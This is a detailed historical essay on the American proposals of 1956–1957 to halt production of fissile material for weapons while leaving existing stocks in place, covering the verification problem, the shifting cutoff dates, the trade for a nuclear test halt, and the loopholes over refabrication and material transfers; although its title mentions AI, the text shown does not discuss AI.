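# The 1956–1957 proposals to stop making fissile material for weapons while leaving existing stocks in place, and what they imply for limits on AI

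## What was being negotiated in London in 1956 and 1957?

From 1954 to 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated over disarmament in a United Nations subcommittee that met mostly in London. Their agenda ranged from the size of armies to nuclear tests and the abolition of nuclear weapons. In 1956 and 1957 the United States proposed a narrower measure, a production cutoff, under which nobody would make fissile material for weapons after an agreed date but existing weapons would stay. The talks ended in September 1957 without an agreement.

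By 1955 American and Soviet officials had both conceded that inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons. This made a verified ban on all nuclear weapons, the more obvious plan, very hard to defend. That helps explain why the proposals sought to begin disarmament by stopping production while leaving existing stocks in place.

### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the process growing. The weapons of the 1950s used two such materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Both are called fissile material, though diplomats at the time usually wrote "fissionable material". Neither can be mined in a form fit for weapons.

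Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, typically to about 90 percent for weapons. The two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight. The main American method in the 1950s was gaseous diffusion, in which operators turned the uranium into a gas and pumped it against porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through only very slightly more readily, so the plants repeated the step through a thousand or more stages, in enormous buildings that used about as much electricity as a city.

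Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over some days. Workers then remove the fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because the used fuel is intensely radioactive. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified American documents on the cutoff, describes the scale of this work. The Hanford complex in Washington State had nine production reactors. One of its separation plants could process up to 12 tons of used fuel rods a day, and another, which opened in 1956, was more than 1,000 feet long. Five more reactors stood at Savannah River in South Carolina.

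Making fissile material takes far more industry than shaping it into a bomb, which is why the quantity of material limits the number of weapons. The most plutonium weapons a state can build is its stock of plutonium divided by the amount each weapon needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so a tonne of plutonium would have made roughly 165 bombs of that type. (The Hiroshima bomb, a much less efficient design, used about 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.) Better designs need less material per weapon, so the same stock can make more of them, but a state without new material cannot expand its arsenal indefinitely.

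Fissile material also decays slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million. When a weapon wears out or becomes obsolete, engineers can take it apart and reuse the material. Closing every plant would therefore stop the stock from growing but would not by itself shrink it. The plants are large and hard to conceal, but a government can store the compact finished material almost anywhere.

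### The London Subcommittee

The UN General Assembly set up its Disarmament Commission in January 1952, and the Commission's five-power Subcommittee first met in May 1954. The Subcommittee negotiated in private, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a history written under contract to the US government's arms control agency. But the governments understood that the verbatim record would eventually become public, so each delegate was also speaking to a later audience. The 1956 session ran from 19 March to 4 May, and the 1957 session from 18 March to 6 September.

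Four of the five members were NATO allies, and the fifth was the Soviet Union. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. France did not test one until 1960, and giving up new fissile material in 1957 would have meant giving up the bomb as well.

President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, decided American policy from Washington, and Harold Stassen conducted the talks for them. Eisenhower chose Stassen to review all disarmament policy after the National Security Council discussed the subject on 10 February 1955, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows. Stassen became the President's special assistant in March and joined the American delegation to the Disarmament Commission in August.

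Two other Americans could make his work difficult. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of the plants that made the fissile material. Admiral Arthur Radford chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, until August 1957. Valerian Zorin led the Soviet delegation in 1957; Andrei Gromyko had spoken for it in early 1955. Jules Moch represented France throughout, and Anthony Nutting represented Britain until November 1956, according to the State Department's *List of Persons*.

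### The admission of 1955

For years the Soviet government had demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons before any inspection, while the Western governments wanted inspection first. In September 1954 the Soviet government dropped this demand and agreed to negotiate on a British and French plan for disarming in stages. By March 1955 both sides' drafts combined cuts in conventional forces with an end to nuclear weapons production and, eventually, the conversion of existing nuclear material to peaceful uses. Clemens and Griffiths judge this overlap to have been potentially the widest area of agreement between East and West since 1945.

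A ban of that kind requires somebody to confirm that the weapons are gone. According to the United Nations record, a speaker in the General Assembly argued in December 1955 that control therefore had to come before prohibition, since someone had to supervise the destruction of existing bombs. But a supervisor who watches a government destroy a thousand bombs learns only that a thousand are gone. To know that none remain, the supervisor has to know how much material the government ever made, subtract what it used up, and compare the result with what it has handed over. Any uncertainty about how much was made could hide a stock, and by 1955 that total included years of production that no outsider had watched.

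American officials had said this among themselves before the Subcommittee met that year. On 4 January 1955 Dulles held a meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955). Major General Herbert Loper, the Defense Department's atomic energy specialist, argued that no plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, because it was impossible to account fully for past production of fissile material. He thought it dangerous for the United States even to keep saying it wanted elimination. Strauss, who said he was speaking from the technical side, agreed that nobody could ever be sure the weapons were gone.

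Loper's department had an interest in arguing that abolition could not be verified, because it held that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. At the same meeting, a State Department official asked whether the committee supported the Defense Department's idea of designing a plan to be as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, said he would not accept such an approach. Loper's argument is more credible because the Soviet government, which had the opposite interest, soon conceded something similar.

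On 10 May 1955, in proposals that otherwise went a long way towards the Western position, the Soviet Union acknowledged "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspection and for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said more bluntly the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The Soviet wording was about evasion and secret manufacture, whereas Loper's point was about the accounts of past production. Clemens and Griffiths nonetheless read the text as an acknowledgment that hidden stockpiles were an undeniable possibility. That seems fair, because an inspector faces the same problem with a bomb made secretly last year as with one left out of a government's declaration.

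Despite this admission, the Soviet proposals still called for complete nuclear disarmament, in two one-year stages. Moch called the move historic, and added "that the whole thing looks too good to be true." The American delegation was also inconsistent. In March it had joined its allies in a plan that ended with eliminating all nuclear weapons, but that same month it had told the Subcommittee that gaps in the accounts of past production cast doubt on any guarantee that they had been eliminated. Stassen resolved this on 6 September 1955 by placing a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before that summer's Geneva summit. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into methods of control.

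In December, a spokesman for the sponsors of a draft United Nations resolution said that practically every speaker had recognised that no known scientific method could account for all nuclear weapons material, according to the UN record of the debate. The sponsors concluded that they could not base a treaty on a ban that nobody could enforce. The resolution, which the General Assembly passed on 16 December by 56 votes to 7, gave priority to measures against surprise attack and to whatever safeguarded disarmament was feasible at the time. The Assembly also asked governments to continue the "scientific search" for ways to inspect and control nuclear weapons material, as quoted in a later UN document.

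The Yugoslav delegate, Mates, complained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) that the technical argument had displaced a promising negotiation and become the main source of controversy in the second half of the year. In his view, the technical difficulties were insurmountable only when combined with a lack of minimal trust. He had a point, since governments that trusted one another could have accepted a margin of error. But that trust was missing, and Dulles had said in January that he doubted any disarmament plan could work with a powerful country that the United States did not trust.

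### The weapons that already existed

The arsenals were growing quickly while the delegates talked.

| Nuclear warheads | 1955 | 1957 | 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2,422 | about 5,500 | 18,638 |
| Soviet Union (estimates) | 200 | about 660 | 1,605 |
| Britain (estimates) | 14 | 20–30 | 42 |

The American figures are official counts that the US government has since declassified. The Soviet and British figures are later estimates by researchers, and the Soviet ones in particular are less precise than they look. None of these numbers was public in 1957. They are also counts of warheads, which are an imperfect guide to fissile material because weapons contain different amounts and every nuclear state held some material outside its weapons.

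Even with a generous allowance for error, the Soviet arsenal was somewhere between an eighth and a twelfth the size of the American one throughout. Most of the build-up was still to come, so a government that looked only at the existing stock in 1957 would have missed the larger part of the problem. The United States added more than 13,000 warheads between 1957 and 1960, well over twice as many as it had when the London talks ended, partly because of the huge expansion of American enrichment and plutonium capacity in the 1950s that Burr describes.

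At the January 1955 meeting, Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, had suggested a way around the accounting problem. He observed that inspection was becoming harder as inventories grew, and wondered whether to start with "the narrow end of the wedge" and test inspection on a smaller task, perhaps confirming that the production of nuclear material had stopped. Dulles was unenthusiastic at the time and inclined to agree with Loper that other subjects offered a better chance of agreement with the Soviet Union.

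Conventional weapons raised a version of the same problem in the London talks. The Soviet government proposed an initial cut of 15 percent in armaments, with only partial inspection. Stassen's delegation replied, in a paper among the State Department records, that it did not know how many arms the Soviet Union had and so could not tell what a 15 percent cut would amount to. It suggested negotiating instead over specific quantities of identified types of weapon, which could be cut without a count of the whole stock.

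A British representative later said, in a United Nations record, that by 1957 all five governments had agreed to concentrate on partial disarmament because they recognised that a comprehensive plan was out of reach. In a United Nations transcript of the Subcommittee from that year, Soviet delegates were still calling the prohibition of atomic weapons an urgent and burning problem, so the governments had not agreed on the goal. The delegates had to decide whether to limit future production of fissile material for weapons when nobody could count the existing stocks.

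## What did the United States propose to stop producing, and when?

The United States proposed that governments stop using newly made fissile material in weapons. Between March 1956 and August 1957, its officials kept changing the cutoff date and what the Soviet Union would get in return. Under every version, the plants that made fissile material could have kept running, but after the cutoff governments would have had to put new material to peaceful use, for instance as reactor fuel, or stockpile it under international supervision. They could still have built new weapons from material made before the cutoff.

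| Version | When the cutoff would begin | What would happen to nuclear tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's letter to Bulganin, 1 March 1956 | No date, but air and ground inspection had to be working | No terms |
| Stassen's draft, 29 June 1956 | 1 July 1957, with inspection complete by then | They would end on the same day |
| Decisions of 21 November 1956, followed by the UN proposal of 14 January 1957 | One month after inspection was working (the November rule) | Limits would follow an agreement on the cutoff (the January statement) |
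| London position, spring 1957 | About 1 April 1958, with inspection in place by 1 March | Stassen suggested a 12-month halt |
| Delegation paper, after the decisions of 25 May 1957 | One month after inspection, so about August 1959 or later | 12-month halt from the start of the treaty |
| Stassen's memorandum to Zorin, 31 May 1957 | 1 April 1959 or soon after, with inspection in place by 1 March | 10-month halt from the start of the treaty |
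| Western working paper, 29 August 1957 | Within a month of inspection being in place | Halt of up to two years, if the cutoff began within that time |

### The first date

Eisenhower made the offer in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R.* (1956), which he wrote on 1 March and released on 6 March. "Assuming the satisfactory operation of our air and ground inspection system", he wrote, the United States would work out arrangements so that new fissile material anywhere in the world no longer went into weapons stockpiles. The inspection system was meant to warn of surprise attack. At a summit in Geneva the previous July, Eisenhower had suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and Bulganin had proposed inspection teams on the ground. Aerial photographs can reveal a plutonium plant but not where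 its plutonium goes. Eisenhower left tracking the plutonium to "suitable and safeguarded arrangements" that the governments had yet to devise.

Eisenhower named no date. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (4 August 1956), he wrote that the cutoff would apply "after a date to be agreed upon" and complained that Bulganin had never responded.

By then Stassen had recommended, in a report to the President of 29 June, that all states agree to a cutoff on 1 July 1957. He wanted the inspection system finished before then. Eisenhower reviewed the draft with his senior advisers on 11 September, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Summary of Conference at White House* (1956). That left less than ten months before the cutoff to design an inspection system, get the Soviet Union to accept it and install it. Strauss objected that nobody could finish in time,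 and Radford doubted that a reliable system was practical at all.

Dulles suggested 31 December 1957 instead, "or as soon thereafter as an effective inspection system has been installed". The inspection condition changed the proposal more than the extra six months did, because the cutoff would now be delayed for as long as it took to set up inspection. Eisenhower agreed, and at the end of the meeting he asked the departments for a joint paper by 15 October, on the understanding that limits on both production and tests would depend on inspection already being in place.

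He also dropped the assumption in his March letter that the aerial photography had to come before any other agreement. When Radford and Wilson asked whether it did, he said no. From then on the cutoff depended on its own inspection system rather than on the one against surprise attack.

On 21 November 1956 Eisenhower and his advisers adopted Stassen's cutoff as policy but removed its calendar date. Burr recounts that the cutoff would instead start "one month after the establishment of a satisfactorily functioning inspections system".

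The United States then took the proposal to the United Nations. On 14 January 1957 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador there, put it to the First Committee, where the General Assembly deals with disarmament. Burr dates the American memorandum 12 January, while a United Nations index of committee documents connects it with a statement of 14 January. Both dates are probably right, though the fourteenth is the better one for the proposal itself. The twelfth was a Saturday, and the official record of the meeting on Monday the fourteenth lists the memorandum among the papers for that item, so the delegation most likely submitted the text over the weekend, before Lodge presented it.

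Lodge asked for an agreement "at an early date" and named no day, as the United Nations' *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* (1957) shows. He gave the accounting problem as the reason for starting with future production. He put forward four other proposals alongside the cutoff:

- limits on nuclear tests
- a ceiling of 2.5 million men each for the American and Soviet armed forces, and 750,000 each for the British and French
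- international inspection of attempts to send objects through outer space
- inspection against surprise attack

These American proposals did not yet form a package. According to a United Nations record, a speaker in the same committee on 25 January called them "mainly individual ones". The exception was the limits on tests, which Lodge had made conditional on the cutoff.

### From 1958 to 1959

In London that spring, the American delegation again used a calendar date. It wanted the inspection system in place by 1 March 1958, which under the November rule implied a cutoff about a month later. Stassen later explained to Zorin why he had given up on that timetable, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957). The Soviet delegation had not responded to the timetable, and the Soviet proposal of 18 March 1957 put the end of nuclear weapons manufacture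 in a second stage, planned for 1959. Stassen inferred that the Soviet government would not accept a cutoff during 1958.

Eisenhower settled a new American position at a White House conference on 25 May. Stassen's delegation wrote it up in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957). The delegation estimated that the three nuclear powers would have inspection working in "July 1959 or later" and would stop making fissile material for weapons one month later.

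A few days later Stassen gave Zorin a memorandum that set 1 March 1959 as the date for the inspection system and put the cutoff one month later, "or as soon thereafter as possible". He presented this as a concession because it deferred the spring date by a year, but it was also at least four months earlier than his own delegation's estimate.

Dulles (1957), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, dated the memorandum to 31 May and told Stassen on 4 June that it "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure". Stassen (1957), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, had already insisted on 2 June that he had presented only an informal talking paper, not a "paper of U.S. proposals". In his *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*, he explained that he had read the talking paper aloud to Zorin and then handed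 over a copy to prevent misunderstanding. He believed that he had stayed within his instructions and made no new commitments.

Dulles did not say in his telegram which passages he objected to. Stassen had some flexibility on the dates because the delegation had called them estimates in its paper. He wrote in his memorandum only that the United States was prepared to "favorably consider" a test halt in exchange for the cutoff. Still, he had given the Soviet delegation a firmer and earlier date than the one his own delegation had just written down. The memorandum is good evidence of what Stassen was ready to trade, but weaker evidence of what Washington would have signed.

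The British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, had not known that Stassen would hand over the memorandum. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his later comment that its "vital new point" was an early fixed date for banning military production. A fixed date was not really new, since the Americans had been using an earlier one in the spring. Macmillan may have paid little attention to that earlier date while an agreement looked remote.

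### Inspection before the cutoff

The delegation's paper of late May gives the fullest picture of the order in which things would have happened:

1. The treaty takes effect, which the delegation expected in July 1958. States without nuclear weapons give up the right to make them.
2. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain design and install a system for inspecting the production of fissile material.
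3. One month after the system is in place, the three governments stop putting new material into weapons.
4. They then begin to transfer agreed amounts of old material to peaceful uses.

The cutoff, the third step, comes after inspection, the second, because neither side was prepared to stop on trust. If the cutoff had come first, the United States would have given up new weapons material with no way of knowing whether Soviet plants were still supplying the Soviet arsenal, and the Soviet Union would have been in the same position. With inspection first, each government could keep producing until it could check on the other.

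Each delay enlarged the exemption for existing stocks, because everything the plants made before the cutoff date would join those stocks, which the agreement would mostly leave in place. The Americans did not discuss this effect when they changed the dates. Stassen's first date, 1 July 1957, was 21 months before the date he gave Zorin, 1 April 1959. Strauss had remarked at the September 1956 meeting that American plants were by then making in a month what they had once made in a year.

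The rule also made it easy for a government to delay. It could accept the cutoff in principle, argue at length over the design of the inspection system, and keep making fissile material for weapons in the meantime. A fixed date would have prevented this, but it would also have obliged both sides to stop on that day even if the inspectors were not ready, which Eisenhower had ruled out in September 1956.

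States without nuclear weapons would not have had this delay. In his memorandum Stassen wanted them to renounce nuclear weapons "as of the effective date of the treaty". If the treaty had taken effect in July 1958, France would have had to give up its weapons programme at once, while the three nuclear powers kept making weapons material for another nine months on Stassen's dates, or at least a year on his delegation's estimate. The delegation's paper would also have let a government suspend its obligations, in whole or in part, by giving written notice that another party had committed an important violation or that some other state's actions had prejudiced its own security.

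### The exchange for a halt to nuclear tests

The Soviet Union wanted to deal with nuclear tests separately from other disarmament issues. On 27 March 1956 it proposed ending thermonuclear tests whether or not governments could agree on general disarmament, according to an American chronology posted online by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. In July, according to another page of the chronology, the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, repeated that the question of tests could be "settled independently". Three days earlier, the American representative, James Wadsworth, had told the Disarmament Commission that the United States needed to keep testing as long as there was no safeguarded agreement to limit or eliminate nuclear weapons.

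The Soviet government was asking for an end to tests, and the American government was asking for an end to the production of weapons material. Under Stassen's draft of June 1956, both would have stopped on 1 July 1957. In January 1957, Lodge put production first, saying that it would become possible to limit and eventually eliminate tests once governments had negotiated control over future production. Until then, the United States offered only to work out advance notice of tests and limited international observation.

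Stassen thought this was too little. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957) records his proposal to suspend tests for twelve months while inspectors installed the system for the cutoff. He said that France would be ready to test a weapon within two years, and that merely limiting tests would not persuade it and other states to forgo nuclear weapons. During the twelve months, those states could see whether the nuclear powers were really preparing to stop production.

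Strauss was willing to limit the size, number or fallout of tests. But he thought a complete halt would finish the American weapons programme because scientists would drift away from the laboratories, and he expected that testing would be hard to resume. Dulles did not see how one year could solve the fourth-country problem when other states could spend it preparing their own tests. Stassen conceded part of Strauss's case at the National Security Council on 23 May. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records his admission that world opinion would make it difficult for the United States to resume testing even if the Soviet Union had not acted in good faith. Even so, he told the Council that he could probably get the cutoff if the United States offered a partial suspension with it.

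The American position after the 25 May conference included a twelve-month halt to testing from the day the treaty took effect, and a statement that the United States intended to resume testing afterwards unless governments agreed otherwise. Stassen offered Zorin a ten-month halt and told him that the United States would favourably consider the Soviet proposal for a temporary halt if the Soviet Union did the same for the American proposal for a cutoff. He called the two "inseparable".

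He also offered more than the delegation's paper did for the period after the ten-month halt. An international Board of Control could prolong the halt, or limit the size of later tests or the radioactive material they released. This offer may have been weaker than it looked, because the delegation's paper required both American and Soviet votes for any significant decision by the board. Under that rule, either government could have blocked an extension.

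In September 1956 Eisenhower had said that both the cutoff and a halt to tests had to wait for inspection. By late May 1957 the Americans still held to this for the cutoff, but they were prepared to stop testing on the first day of the treaty and install the detection system afterwards. Stassen maintained in his memorandum that nobody could detect every test without such a system, but he recognised "some disadvantages" in waiting for it. In April he had argued that the risk was limited because only part of the year would pass before the inspection system was in place. That argument would not have worked for the cutoff, which was supposed to be permanent, because plutonium that a government diverted during an uninspected year would still be in its stockpile decades later.

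The dates also affected the value of the exchange. If the treaty had taken effect in July 1958, a twelve-month testing halt would have ended in July 1959. By the delegation's estimate, the cutoff would have started in August 1959 at the earliest, so the United States could have resumed testing before anyone had stopped making weapons material. By Stassen's figures, the halt would have lasted until May 1959 and the cutoff would have begun in April, so the two would have overlapped by about a month.

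### The package of 29 August 1957

Eisenhower changed the terms again on 21 August. In his *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957), he offered to suspend tests for up to two years if the Soviet Union agreed that, within that period, a "permanent cessation" of fissile material production for weapons would begin and governments would install the inspection systems. Britain, France and Canada joined the offer.

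This closed the gap in the earlier timetable, since the cutoff now had to begin before the test halt ended. It also put some pressure on any government inclined to delay inspection, because the United States would presumably have resumed testing if the cutoff had not begun within two years. But the exchange was still unequal, because the Soviet Union would have given up new weapons material permanently in return for a US test halt of two years at most.

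Eight days later the four Western governments submitted a working paper to the Subcommittee, *Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament*. According to Burr's summary, they proposed using new fissile material only for non-weapons purposes, starting within a month of international inspection being in place. They also proposed suspending tests and reducing armed forces. Every party would promise not to hand over control of a nuclear weapon or accept one, a pledge that Burr sees as an early form of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

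The plan also included inspection against surprise attack, which the American delegate put first when he described the joint proposals to the General Assembly the following month. In his speech, which the United Nations published, he said inspection would make bad faith so easy to detect that it would not be profitable, and he called this idea the heart of the plan.

Newspapers described the paper as an 11-point package, as in the N.Z. Press Association's *"Show-Down" Likely At Arms Talks*. In the eleventh section the four governments offered it for negotiation "on the understanding that its provisions are inseparable". In its May paper, the delegation had already treated the American terms as parts of a whole except where it stated otherwise. In London, Stassen had used "inseparable" to describe one exchange, the cutoff for the test halt. Now the Soviet Union could have the cutoff or the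 test halt only if it also accepted the reductions in armed forces, the inspection against surprise attack and everything else in the paper.

Linking the measures would prevent a government from accepting the test halt, which was popular and easy to verify in its first months, while refusing the cutoff. A clause linking only those two measures would have done the same, but the four governments linked all of them. Governments friendly to the United States criticised the clause at the General Assembly that autumn, as did the Soviet bloc, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated afterwards.

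Under the August paper, a disagreement over troop levels alone could block the cutoff. Dulles had warned against a similar linkage in April. He thought agreed levels of troops and armaments raised almost insoluble problems, and hoped nobody would tie the more manageable questions to them "and thus prevent the solution of any of them". Stassen told him he had been urging the same approach on the French and British delegates.

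## What would have happened to the material already made?

Whenever the cutoff began, each nuclear power would still have owned the fissile material it had already made. The American rules would have let governments leave material in weapons or take the weapons apart and make new ones from it, which American officials called refabrication. Under the offer that Stassen made to Zorin, material that had not yet gone into a weapon would move to inspected peaceful use. Governments would also later move agreed amounts from weapons to peaceful use, in steps.

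American officials were still revising these rules in the early summer of 1957. In June, after Stassen had given Zorin his memorandum, Eisenhower asked for a clearer statement of policy, and officials from several departments produced the State Department's *US Position on First Phase of Disarmament*.

| | Material inside weapons | Material not yet in weapons | American and Soviet shares of each transfer |
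| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation's paper, late May | Stays, with a right of refabrication | Goes to peaceful use | 55 and 45 percent, or equal shares if the Soviet Union insisted |
| Stassen's memorandum, 31 May | Stays, with a right of refabrication | Goes to peaceful use | Equal shares, or 53 and 47 percent |
| Position paper, June | Stays, with a right of refabrication | Can be used to finish weapons already in manufacture, and to refabricate and maintain others | 55 and 45 percent, or equal shares if the Soviet Union insisted |

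### Refabrication

Officials meeting in Dulles's office on 17 May 1957 told Stassen to specify that his proposals did not exclude refabrication (State Department, *Record of Actions and Decisions Taken at a Meeting*, 1957). His delegation then wrote twice in its May paper that governments should keep the right to refabricate.

In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, Stassen gave Zorin two reasons for it. A government might want weapons that released fewer radioactive particles, or weapons for defence against air attack rather than counter-attack. He also mentioned "other reasons" without listing them.

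The second reason matched a shortage that American officials had already complained about. According to the Eisenhower Library's summary, Strauss told Eisenhower in September 1956 that the United States had to keep stockpiling fissile material for at least another two years, particularly for defensive weapons, and Radford agreed that the country was short of these weapons. After a cutoff, the United States could have reduced this shortage by turning old bombs into air defence warheads.

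Strauss said in April 1957 that, thanks to the testing programme, the United States could now make a family of weapons that produced less strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that collects in bone (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation*, 1957). A long halt to tests would therefore have limited what engineers could do with old material, but in May the Americans were offering a halt of only a year or less.

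The Atomic Energy Commission was already reworking old weapons. *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records that on 15 May Eisenhower asked Strauss whether the programme had reached the stage of "overrefining", because it was remodelling old types of weapon that it then retired. Strauss promised a review. Eisenhower seems to have been worried about waste, but his question shows that giving up refabrication would have meant ending an established part of the weapons programme.

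Refabrication could also have increased the number of warheads. Suppose a government has 100 bombs, each containing 6 kilograms of plutonium. If its engineers develop a design that needs only 4 kilograms, they can take the old bombs apart and make 150 new ones without any new plutonium. The three documents in the table set no limit on the number of warheads, so an arsenal could have kept growing for some time after the cutoff.

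The weapons factories could have stayed open too. If an outsider had discovered in 1960 that a factory was making new bombs, that would not have proved cheating, because the plutonium might have come from old bombs.

### Material not yet in weapons

In April 1957 the American position set no limit on making new weapons from material on hand at the cutoff but not yet in a weapon. Stassen told Dulles on 20 April that this worried the Soviet delegation and that the British and French were suspicious of it too. He said other countries needed some assurance that the United States did not plan to keep making "unlimited supplies of new weapons" from old material. He suggested limiting either how much of this material governments could use or how long they could go on using it.

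A government could have stockpiled fissile material before the cutoff and made weapons from it for years afterwards without breaking the agreement. Its arsenal would then have grown much as it would have with no agreement.

Strauss answered that this "should not present a serious problem". American material went directly from the production plants into weapons, he said, so there was no excess. Even the material that the United States planned to allocate to its allies for power programmes would come out of current weapons production. If he was right, the United States had no reserve from which to build a long series of new weapons, and it could have accepted a limit without giving up much.

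Stassen then asked whether the United States could say it would accept a two-month limit. Strauss wanted to talk to Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, before giving a firm answer, because the Soviet government might be able to deduce sensitive information from such a statement. He did not say what it might deduce, but if a plant's output takes two months to become finished weapons, the pipeline holds two months' production. A Soviet analyst with an estimate of either the production rate or the amount in the pipeline could then work out the other. Stassen suggested that the three of them discuss the question the following Monday.

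As head of the commission that ran the plants, Strauss was in a good position to know how much unused material the United States had. But the other delegations had asked what the agreement would allow, and he told Stassen only what the United States had in April 1957. His answer also didn't cover the Soviet Union, which may have kept its material differently.

The delegation's May paper set a strict rule that the three nuclear powers would transfer to peaceful use "any fissionable material not already contained within nuclear weapons", according to the State Department's text. Stassen passed this on to Zorin as a "clarifying clause" and told him that the United States did not expect to have "any appreciable amount" of such material on the cutoff date. Dulles later objected to the memorandum, but Eisenhower had already approved the rule.

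The United States gave up little by making the concession if Strauss was right about the pipeline. A government with a large reserve of unused material would have given up more, but it could have avoided most of the loss by putting the reserve into weapons before the cutoff. On Stassen's dates, it would have had 22 months to do so.

Checking the rule would also have been difficult. Stassen proposed to inspect the places where governments produced and used fissile material, and the stockpiles of whatever they produced after the cutoff, but not older stockpiles. In practice, a government would have had to transfer only as much old material as it chose to declare.

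In June American officials dropped the clause. Governments could now use material on hand at the cutoff to complete weapons "in course of manufacture", and to refabricate and maintain weapons they already had. This solved a practical problem, because the May rule would presumably have obliged governments to strip half-finished weapons of their material on the cutoff date. But it also created a loophole, because the State Department didn't set a deadline for finishing these weapons, limit their number, or define how far along a weapon had to be. A government could have started a large batch in the last week before the cutoff and finished it whenever it liked.

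The June text is also unclear about whether a government could make new weapons from old material after the cutoff. The obligation covered only future production. In a note, the drafters named two permitted uses for old material but did not forbid others. This left the worries that Stassen had reported in April largely unanswered. The drafters had incorporated comments from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, and the change may have come from those comments.

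### Transfers out of weapons

Stassen also wanted governments to transfer some of the material they had already produced to peaceful use, and officials at the Atomic Energy Commission soon noticed that this went beyond Eisenhower's letter to Bulganin of March 1956. According to minutes written that spring by the Commission's secretary, McCool (1956), an official named Foster pointed out that the Commission's own wording in the letter had covered only future production. Strauss said that someone should tell Stassen.

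Stassen nevertheless told Eisenhower in September that he was only restating what the President had said in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 and mentioned again in the March letter. His claim had some basis, since Eisenhower had suggested in the speech that governments contribute fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. But Stassen's proposal was more demanding, because it called for a negotiated agreement on reciprocal transfers that would reverse the growth of weapons stockpiles.

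In the same paragraph he wrote that the United States would "always" keep a "very substantial" nuclear weapons capability, as would the Soviet Union and Britain, so he did not mean the transfers to end in disarmament. According to the United Nations record, Lodge told the General Assembly's First Committee in January 1957 that the United States would make "generous progressive transfers", but did not mention this reservation. In May the delegation wrote that governments would carry out the transfers "to only a limited degree".

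A government could keep the material in its own country, in a national stockpile under international supervision. It could presumably have recovered the material easily if it suspended its obligations.

Stassen explained to Zorin how the governments would divide each transfer. He began by admitting that the United States did not know precisely how much material the Soviet Union had put into weapons, or how much it would make before April 1959. He also reminded Zorin of a claim made in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, in February 1955 that the Soviet Union was level with the United States in producing hydrogen weapons, if not ahead. That claim would have made it hard for the Soviet government to ask for a much smaller share on the grounds that it was far behind.

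Since Britain was an American ally, Stassen continued, one could argue that the Soviet Union should provide half of each transfer, and the United States and Britain the other half between them. He offered Zorin better terms, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would split equally whatever remained after Britain's contribution. If the Soviet Union thought the United States should give more because it had proposed the transfers, Stassen was willing to make the split 53 percent American and 47 percent Soviet.

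In his example, the United States would contribute 106 kilograms and the Soviet Union 94 to a transfer of 200 kilograms in 1960. These amounts add up to 200, so the example leaves out the British share. If Britain had provided 20 of the 200 kilograms and the other two countries had split the rest in the same ratio, the United States would have provided 95.4 and the Soviet Union 84.6.

Stassen specified material of "comparable analysis", meaning similar composition, which would have prevented a government from matching weapons-grade uranium with the same weight of low-enriched uranium. He said he was not suggesting 200 kilograms as the total. That much plutonium would have been enough for about 33 bombs of the Nagasaki type.

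The 53 percent was within Stassen's instructions, which allowed him to go up to 55. But he started with equal shares, which Washington had approved only in case the Soviet Union insisted on them. That expectation is strange, since equal shares would have required the Soviet Union to contribute more than the 45 percent in the American offer. Perhaps officials thought it would want to appear equal to the United States.

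Nearly equal transfers affect unequal stocks very differently. Suppose one government has 100 units of fissile material and the other has 20. If the larger side contributes 53 percent of the transfers and the smaller side 47 percent, the larger side gives about 1.13 units for every unit the smaller side gives. Once the smaller side has given *x* units, the ratio of the larger stock to the smaller is (100 − 1.13*x*) / (20 − *x*).

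| Given by the smaller side | Given by the larger side | What each has left | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 and 20 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 94.4 and 15 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 88.7 and 10 | 8.9 to 1 |
| 15 | 16.9 | 83.1 and 5 | 16.6 to 1 |

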